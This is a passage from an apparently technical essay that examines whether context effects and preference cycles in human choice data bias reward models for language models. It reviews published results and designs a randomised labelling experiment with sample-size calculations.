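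With several attributes, the matrix M splits into a symmetric part, which only makes the score nonlinear in the attributes, and an antisymmetric part, which can represent cycles and which no fixed score can reproduce. For six attributes, 21 of the 36 extra parameters belong to the symmetric part and 15 to the antisymmetric part. The published totals do not separate the two parts' contributions. A neural reward model can already learn nonlinear scores, so an improvement from the symmetric part gives a developer no reason to abandon the single score.

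The surrogate reduced the loss on District-Smart from 3,432 to 3,371 without the shifting weights, perhaps because people compared the districts feature by feature. If so, their choices departed from Bradley–Terry in the way described earlier, where criteria change between pairs.

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, prove a more general limit on what can be learned from choices between pairs. Their model uses no attributes. Each option raises or lowers the appeal of every other option by a separate amount, and these amounts add up. Choices from sets of a single size are not enough to recover the amounts. For example, if people choose among three options 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, the model is compatible with any choice rates between pairs of them. Data on all the sets of two different sizes are enough, unless those sizes are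 two and the full number of options. Using this model, they strongly rejected IIA in SFWork and SFShop, two widely used choice data sets.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, extend this approach to joint effects of several options. The first layer of their neural network captures the effect of one option on another, and each further layer adds the joint effect of one more option. In their formulation, the compromise effect needs at least two layers, since two extremes together make the middle option attractive. They report that the network predicts synthetic and real-world choices at least as well as rival models. To learn joint effects, such a network needs choices from sets of more than two responses, because a set of two contains no information about them.

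### From better predictions to a better order

A reward model has to rank responses correctly, and the District-Smart data can be used to test this. The original researchers had collected pairwise choices and also asked small groups of people to rank six sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues fitted each model to the pairs, ranked the districts by the inferred utilities and measured agreement with the human rankings using Kendall's τ. The table converts τ to the percentage of pairs in the same order, where 50% is chance. Regularisation means a penalty or prior that discourages extreme values of the parameters that describe how people choose.

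| Model | Loss on held-out pairs | Same order, no regularisation | Same order, with regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3,432 | 58% | – |
| Bower and Balzano | 3,432 | 61% | – |
| Linear context logit | 3,305 | 32% | 64% |
| Surrogate | 3,371 | 42% | 81% |
| Combined | 3,276 | 48% | 76% |

Without regularisation, the three models that predicted choices best gave the worst rankings. The linear context logit predicted held-out pairs much better than Bradley–Terry, but its base weights put most pairs of districts in the wrong order.

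De Peuter and colleagues suspect that participants had different ideas of compactness, and that the flexible models' extra parameters fit this variation. The linear context logit's result may have a simpler explanation. On pairs, its fixed score includes a curved part that a ranking by the base weights alone leaves out. The base weights describe preferences only in a set whose average attributes are all zero, so their meaning depends on where the analyst puts the zero.

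With regularisation, the surrogate reached 81%, a large improvement on 58% and the best evidence so far that a more realistic model of choice can recover better utilities. But the result depended on the regularisation and the prior. De Peuter and colleagues tuned the regularisation on one of the six rankings they then used for evaluation. Their prior fixed the noise in the chooser's direct estimate of utility near 25, at least ten times the spread of the utilities, and set errors in the attribute comparisons close to zero. In effect, they assumed that people judged districts almost entirely by noting which one was higher on each measure. That may be true of district shapes, but applying the assumption to text would require a similar check against separately collected rankings.

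The surrogate's built-in assumptions help most when data are scarce. De Peuter and colleagues simulated interviews with 75 of the Dumbalska participants. In each interview, the program picked the most informative of the recorded questions 25 times and learned from the recorded answers. From the first answer onwards, both versions of the surrogate predicted the remaining choices significantly better than the other models. The linear context logit had predicted almost as well as the surrogate with hundreds of choices per person, but it did much worse here because it has to learn from data the context effects that are built into the surrogate. The participants' true utilities were unknown, so the simulation again tested only how well the models predicted choices.

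The true utilities were known in three simulated design tasks. In the first two, the program asked a simulated designer to choose among designs for a car's crash structure or a water drainage network, and it could recommend good designs after about 10 questions. In the third, it learned a simulated chemist's priorities for synthesising molecules, and its top recommendations suited the chemist better than those of AiZynthFinder, a planning program that has a fixed utility function and received no information about the chemist's preferences. However, all the simulated users chose according to the surrogate itself, so the tasks show that the method can recover utilities when its model of people is correct. They do not compare the method with Bradley–Terry.

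De Peuter and colleagues suggest language-model training as a future application. Their surrogate works only for choice sets of a fixed size and needs a list of attributes for each response. They also point out that the surrogate does not account for the work of reading and interpreting a text.

### Language models without a single score

Researchers who work on language models have instead kept pairwise data and replaced the single score with a more flexible comparison. The General Preference Model from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* gives each response a list of numbers, or vector. In two dimensions, with vectors of length 1, each response is a point on a circle, and the log-odds that one response beats another are proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Three responses spaced evenly around the circle form a cycle in which each beats the next by the same margin. With enough dimensions,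 the model can represent any pattern of pairwise log-odds.

For pairs, the General Preference Model's formula matches a version of the model by Seshadri and colleagues, and it has the form of the antisymmetric part of the linear context logit. The General Preference Model can therefore fit cycles, but it cannot show how a third response would change a labeller's choice.

The researchers first tested the model on the four data sets of cycles they had constructed from UltraFeedback ratings. It reached 100% accuracy, while Bradley–Terry scored between 50% and 63%. No ranking can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so Bradley–Terry could not have exceeded 67% on cycles of three. The test pairs involved the same responses as the training pairs, so the result shows that the model can represent a cycle but does not show whether it can predict one among new responses.

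On ordinary preference data, the General Preference Model's gain over Bradley–Terry varied with the base model. The researchers trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two responses. With Gemma 2B, a small Google model, as the base, the best General Preference Model scored 82.3% and Bradley–Terry 74.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%.

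The ability to represent cycles is unlikely to explain these gains. It cannot raise the score directly, because a test item with two responses cannot contain a cycle. The General Preference Model differs from Bradley–Terry in other ways, such as a component that rescales the comparison for each prompt. The researchers varied these components but did not add them to a single-score model. Among 16 versions based on Llama, scores ranged from 90.2% to 91.9%, and three versions did worse than Bradley–Terry. Design choices unrelated to cycles therefore made as much difference as the switch from one score to a vector. All 16 versions based on Gemma beat Bradley–Terry by more than 5 points. The gain was much smaller with Llama, the stronger base model, so it seems more likely to come from added capacity or easier training than from a better account of human preferences.

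The effect on tuned language models is also ambiguous. In all 12 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, models tuned with the General Preference Model beat the reference answers more often than those tuned with Bradley–Terry, but in 10 of the 12 they did so less often after the evaluation adjusted for length. In one case, three rounds of tuning increased the average answer length to 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 with Bradley–Terry. The researchers suggest that their model may better capture the value of comprehensive answers. It may also have learned a stronger bias towards length.

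Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that a two-dimensional General Preference Model cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. The model places responses on a circle, where each beats only those on one side of it. The members of a cycle are spread all the way around the circle, so no response can beat them all. The paper's hybrid model adds an ordinary score difference to the cyclic term, so an excellent response can win every comparison while the others still form a cycle.

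They tested the models on RewardBench 2, which asks for the best of four responses. The table shows the average scores in percent.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model, 2 and 4 dimensions | Hybrid, 2 and 4 cyclic dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9 | 55.3 and 56.4 | 57.6 and 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 70.1 and 69.7 | 71.0 and 70.7 |

The General Preference Model's large advantage with Gemma did not recur here. The hybrid gained 0.6 to 1.7 points over Bradley–Terry. Removing one of its technical components changed its score by −1.1 to +0.6 points, so gains of this size are weak evidence about cycles. Huang and colleagues also cite the hybrid's results on questions with several equally good answers as evidence that it handles complex preferences. The scores in that category are all multiples of 1/102, so the improvement over Bradley–Terry amounts to one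 test item with Llama and two with Gemma.

The cyclic term may not measure only cycles either. It measures only cycles if the vectors average to zero, but in one of the Gemma models the average was about (0.13, −0.51), which has a length of 0.53. A response's average margin in the cyclic term can then be as large as 0.53, compared with a maximum of 1 in any single comparison. This average margin works like a second score for the response. Huang and colleagues accept that the term may capture some of the ordinary ranking.

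Their best results after tuning came from a schedule that shifts some weight from the single score to the cyclic term during training. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the model tuned this way with Gemma-based preferences had a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry with a standard schedule. By their formula, the single score had a weight of 2 and the cyclic term a weight of 0 in the first round, and the weights were 1.58 and 0.42 in the third, so the most successful training still relied mainly on the single score.

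Giving up the single score also makes it harder for a developer to select responses. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, no response is best. The usual solution is to compare each response with all the others and average the results, but near-copies can change which response comes first, as in the experiment with descriptions of Paris. The choice then depends on what else the developer sampled, even if no labeller saw more than two responses at once.

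## An experiment that would decide the question

A decisive experiment would collect people's choices between the same two responses, with and without a third, on many prompts, and train the same reward model on each set of choices. Psychologists have measured context effects in people but haven't trained reward models on the choices. Xu and colleagues did train reward models, but on labels that GPT-4 produced for a single prompt.

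Researchers have already run randomised experiments on how people give preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), they taught participants the true reward function of a task and then randomly varied how participants were asked for preferences. One experiment changed only the question, which was originally "Which path do you prefer?" For text, nobody knows the true reward, so the baseline has to be people's choices when they see the pair alone.

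AI labellers would be cheaper, but their answers can depend on how researchers ask the question and which model they use. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) therefore recommends checking AI judgements against human ones where possible.

### Five arms on the same pairs

Suppose researchers choose 4,000 prompts and, for each, two target responses of similar quality that differ in length by about 100 words. Labellers pick the best response on the screen. The software randomly selects which version of a prompt each labeller sees, and never shows anyone the same prompt twice. The mix of labellers therefore differs between arms only by chance.

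| Arm | What labellers see |
|---|---|
| Pair alone | The two targets |
| Balanced | The targets and a decoy meant to help the longer one on half of the screens and the shorter one on the rest |
| Decoy | The targets and a decoy always meant to help the longer one |
| Duplicate | The targets and a close paraphrase of the longer one |
| Flips | The two targets, but the researchers later reverse some labels at random |

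The researchers could make a decoy for the longer target by keeping its length and structure but removing a step or weakening an explanation. They would need a pilot study, because decoys often fail or backfire when people cannot easily see which option is worse. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that the strength of the bias in language models also depended on how the decoy's qualifications compared with those of the other candidates. The experiment would still work if the decoys consistently hurt the longer target instead of helping it, because a consistent effect in either direction would bias the reward model.

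The duplicate arm resembles what ordinary sampling produces. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) sampled sets of four responses from 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values, although many people in their survey preferred such responses.

The flip rate should match the number of labels that the third response changes. To estimate it, a separate group of labellers could judge the same pair twice, several weeks apart. Suppose that 20% change their answer when they see the pair alone both times, and 23% do so when the second screen includes a decoy. Random flips at rate e would produce the same increase if

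0.20 + e(1 − 2 × 0.20) = 0.23

so e is 0.05. This estimate misses changes on pairs where a labeller is completely undecided, because their answers already differ half the time. Flips need no new labels, however, so the researchers can also train at 10% and 20%.

### Which choices to train on

A choice is usable only if it is for either of the two targets. If IIA holds, these choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the same scores in every arm. The researchers can therefore discard the other choices, leave the third response out of training, and give every reward model the same pairs and the same number of labels.

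Leaving the decoys out of the training data removes a serious confound. They are long, flawed responses that almost always lose, so a reward model trained on the complete sets might learn that long responses are bad. That could hide an increase in the weight on length or look like a context effect in the opposite direction. A second analysis should still fit the multinomial logit to the complete sets, since developers who collect such data would probably train on all of it.

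### Why the learning curve decides

The researchers would train reward models on 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 usable labels from each arm, with several random seeds at each size. They would also collect a second, independent set of labels on the pair alone. Comparing reward models trained on the two pair-alone sets would show how much they differ from sampling error alone.

The researchers can measure the share of new pairs that a reward model orders differently from the pair-alone model. Fresh labellers then judge those pairs, again with nothing else on the screen, to show which model was right more often. The researchers can also estimate the weight each model puts on length. They would first multiply each model's scores by whatever constant best fits the fresh labels, because otherwise the shrinkage that random flips cause could look like a change in that weight. They would then regress the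 score gap on the difference in length, controlling for the fresh choice rate.

A difference measured at only one sample size could come from noise or bias. For two independently trained models, with targets that differ in length by 100 words and choice rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference in length weight is about 2.83/√n. The table compares the typical difference with and without a lasting context effect of 0.20, which would shift a choice rate from 50% to 55%.

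| Usable labels per arm | Sampling error only | Sampling error and a bias of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 4,000 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 16,000 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

A difference due to noise halves each time the researchers quadruple the data, while a difference due to bias levels off. They can estimate the level b by fitting

squared difference = b² + s²/n

where s measures the sampling error. Real networks will not follow this formula exactly. Since random flips alone made the reward models that Wu trained rely more on length, an increase in that weight is not enough to demonstrate a context effect. The curve for the decoy arm has to level off away from the curve for the flips arm as well as the one for the pair alone.

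### What best-of-N selection would add

The last measure is the quality of the responses developers select using the reward model. The reward model's own scores can't measure this. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used reward models trained on flipped labels to choose among them. Even the model trained with 50% of labels flipped gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. But when Wu rescored those picks with a model trained on clean labels, they scored no higher than randomly chosen ones.

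In the proposed experiment, new labellers would compare the picks of two reward models, and the researchers would record the picks' length. Suppose quality and length vary independently among the samples, with standard deviations of 1 score unit and 100 words, and the baseline model gives length no weight. A bias of 0.20 score units per hundred words would make the picks about 20 words longer with four samples and 35 words longer with 16. But with 16 samples, the picks' quality would fall by only 2% of what selection gains over a random pick. Detecting such a small loss would take about 27,000 comparisons, so the change in length is the more practical measure.

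If the paraphrases are fully interchangeable with the longer target, the bias in the duplicate arm is −0.69. The picks from 16 samples would be about 100 words shorter and lose 18% of the gain in quality. About 320 comparisons would be enough to detect that loss. A permanent bias can therefore matter very little or a good deal to a developer, depending on its size.

### What each side predicts

Both sides expect little change in the balanced arm, where opposite effects should cancel and leave slightly smaller score gaps. They also agree that a reward model trained on random flips should approach the order found when pairs are shown alone as the data grow. They disagree about the decoy and duplicate arms.

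| Arm | Context effects are small next to noise | Context effects are a systematic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | The length weight converges on the pair-alone value | The length weight levels off at a different value |
| Duplicate | The length weight converges, because few people treat the paraphrases as interchangeable | The length weight levels off up to 0.69 lower |
| Order of new pairs, both arms | Reversals become rarer with more data | Some reversals remain, and fresh labels contradict them |

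The number of lasting reversals depends on how close the pairs are. If the rates at which people prefer the longer target are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, a bias of 0.20 towards the longer target reverses the pairs with rates between 45% and 50%, which are about 12% of all pairs. Full vote splitting in the duplicate arm would reverse about 42%.

The researchers should decide in advance how small a bias must be to count as negligible. One reasonable threshold is a difference of 0.08 in length weight, which moves a rate from 50% to 52%. With 16,000 labels per arm, the 95% confidence interval for this difference extends about 0.04 either way. If the interval lies entirely above 0.08 or entirely below −0.08, and the curve has levelled off there, the result would count against the view that context effects are lost in the noise. If the intervals for both the decoy and duplicate arms lie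 entirely between −0.08 and 0.08, the result would count against the view that context effects are an important bias.

The duplicate arm alone could also well show a lasting effect, since vote splitting does not depend on a change of judgement. Even a lasting effect in both arms would not contradict the claim that labelling in pairs is safe, because labellers in both arms see three responses.

### How many labels

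For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of usable choices needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 usable choices per arm, and detecting one from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800. If people split evenly between the targets when they see the pair alone, and those who prefer the longer one split evenly between it and its paraphrase, a quarter of the choices in the duplicate arm are unusable. That arm then needs about 2,080 labels to yield 1,560 usable ones.

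The formula treats choices as independent, so the researchers should spread them over many prompts. Suppose the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 1,560 choices per arm, the standard error of the average shift is about 1.8 points if every choice comes from a different prompt, but 3.1 points if they come from only 16 prompts. With 16 prompts, a true shift of 5 points would often go undetected.

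These numbers are enough to find a shift but not to show that it persists, so the largest training sets have 16,000 labels. The pair alone needs 32,000 because the researchers collect its labels twice. The balanced arm can take half of its labels from the decoy arm, because that half uses exactly the same screens. Allowing for unusable choices, the whole experiment needs about 78,000 training labels. Community Alignment, the data set that Zhang and colleagues released with their paper, is about three times as large, with 233,319 comparisons, each a choice from four responses.

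### Confounds

Three responses take longer to read than two, and tired labellers may skim or fall back on length. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a public data set of conversations in which language models were asked for at most 50 words, to reduce fatigue and stop length from influencing preferences. An experiment about length can't use such a tight cap. But labellers in the balanced arm also read three responses, so comparing them with labellers in the decoy arm removes most of the difference in reading load.

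Longer responses may also be better, but a preference for them on those grounds is the same in every arm and cancels out when the researchers compare arms. The network's own tendency to favour length might not. To check, they could train another reward model on screens where the decoy always helps the shorter target, which would take about 8,000 more labels. A decoy effect should then move the length weight in the opposite direction, but the network's tendency should not change sign.

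Differences in taste between people can look like a change of judgement. Suppose people split 50–50 between the targets, and then 10% of them pick the third response instead, all of whom would have chosen the shorter target. The longer target then gets 50 of the 90 usable choices, or 56%, even though nobody has changed their mind about the targets. If only 3% pick the third response, this effect can shift the rate by at most about 1.5 points.

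To separate the two explanations, the researchers would ask labellers who pick the third response which target they prefer, then add these answers to the usable choices. If vote splitting caused the shift in the duplicate arm, the shift should disappear. If the decoy changed how people judged the targets, the shift in the decoy arm should remain.

A third response can also contain useful information. If it gives the correct date of an event, labellers may notice that one of the targets gives the wrong date and choose better as a result. Decoys and paraphrases should therefore contain no facts that are missing from the targets. Including some prompts with checkable answers would show whether the extra response makes people more accurate.

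The evaluation labels could carry the same bias as the training labels. If the researchers tested the decoy-arm reward model on held-out choices from the decoy arm, the bias would raise its accuracy. The evaluation labels must therefore come from different people, who have seen only the pair.

Even those labels may be biased in ways that every arm shares. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses that AI judges had rejected, making them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges reversed about 35% of their verdicts when comparing responses in pairs, but only 9% when scoring each one separately. Ratings of single responses would therefore be a useful second check, though they may be too coarse to register small differences. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85–93% of the pairs that the researchers built to be equal in quality.

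### Interfaces that show only pairs

A different experiment is needed to test whether labellers carry context effects from one pair to the next. Every screen shows two responses, but the software randomises which other responses to the same prompt each labeller sees first. Before comparing the two targets, half of the labellers compare a decoy for the longer target with an unrelated response. The other half compare a decoy for the shorter target with that same unrelated response.

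If memory works like a decoy on the screen and shifts choices by 5 points in each direction, labellers will choose the longer target 55% of the time after one history and 45% after the other. Detecting this difference takes only about 390 choices per history. Varying the number of unrelated prompts between the two screens would show how quickly the effect fades. If it disappears after one or two, developers can avoid it by never showing the same prompt twice in a row.

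A lasting difference would be evidence against the claim that pairwise comparisons remove context effects. A null result would support that claim for this kind of interface, but it would not rule out preference cycles that arise when labellers use different criteria for different pairs.

Some developers could run this test without collecting new labels. If their software shows several pairs per prompt in random order and records that order, they can check whether choices between two responses depend on what the labeller had already seen.

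### Tests on existing data

An observational version of the main experiment tests whether the order of two responses varies with the other responses shown. Tripathi and colleagues ran this test on AI judges with the UltraFeedback data set. They had two Llama 3 models rank three responses, then replaced one response and checked whether the order of the other two reversed. When the replaced response came last, the order reversed in 7.1% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter model and 10.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The rates rose to 13.5% and 17.0% when it came first.

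These figures need a baseline from repeated rankings of identical sets. A judge that randomly departed from its usual verdict 4–9% of the time would produce the same range of reversals without any context effect. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines the appropriate baseline as the stability of a judge's output when the prompt, responses, response order and settings stay the same.

With human data, the main danger is that different people see different choice sets. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gives an example in which a quarter of the population are cat people and the rest are dog people. Cat people mostly choose between a cat and a dog, while dog people mostly choose between a cat, a dog and a fish. In the resulting data, people choose the dog 50% of the time without the fish and 70% of the time with it. This looks like a violation of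 regularity, but the fish doesn't affect anyone's choice, and the population as a whole would choose the dog 62.5% of the time with or without it.

The problem affects the evidence against IIA that Seshadri and colleagues found in SFWork and SFShop, two data sets on travel in San Francisco. Analysts had inferred each traveller's options from personal circumstances, for example by including walking only for trips under four miles. When Tomlinson and colleagues controlled for travellers' characteristics, the context effects were no longer significant (p = 0.08 and 0.36). Tomlinson and Benson traced strong apparent context effects in Car-Alt, the data set on alternative-fuel cars, to choice sets its designers had matched to each respondent's preferences.

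Controlling for people's characteristics works if those characteristics capture what people want. Researchers can also weight each choice by the inverse of the probability that the person would see that set of options, which works if they know what determined the sets. Tomlinson and colleagues applied both methods to hotel searches on Expedia, and the apparent effects of price weakened but did not disappear. Developers would face the same problem with logs from a chatbot that tailors its suggestions to each user.

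None of the main public data sets of human choices among several chatbot responses is ideal for the test. In PRISM, 1,500 people wrote their own prompts and rated up to four responses, each from a different language model. Two people almost never rated the same pair of responses, so researchers can only test whether one model beats another more often when a particular third model is present. PRISM has 8,011 conversations and 21 models. If the platform had shown every model equally often, there would be about 229 comparisons for each pair of models but only 24 for each pair with a given third model. With 24 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate would be about 10 percentage points, so researchers would have to pool many combinations. The platform also dropped models that failed or took more than 30 seconds, so the set of models shown could depend on the kind of prompt. And since participants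 rated every response separately, nearly identical responses could not split the vote.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt. OpenAI has published the data. Everyone who saw a prompt ranked the same four responses, so no pair appears with different alternatives. A follow-up on 140 of the prompts showed people three responses, but only one came from the original set.

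Community Alignment has the same limitation but offers the best starting point for new work. At least ten people chose among the same four responses for each of 2,582 prompts, which gives more than 25,000 choices. If researchers selected two responses from each set in advance, and these received half of the choices, almost 13,000 would be usable, more than the 9,800 needed to detect a two-point shift. The researchers would then only have to collect about as many new labels comparing just those two responses, from labellers with the same training and the same mix of countries. But the sets probably understate vote splitting, because three of the four responses came from a prompt that asked the model for diverse values. A second sample with ordinary, independently drawn responses would show how much more often near-copies split the vote in the kind of data developers usually collect.
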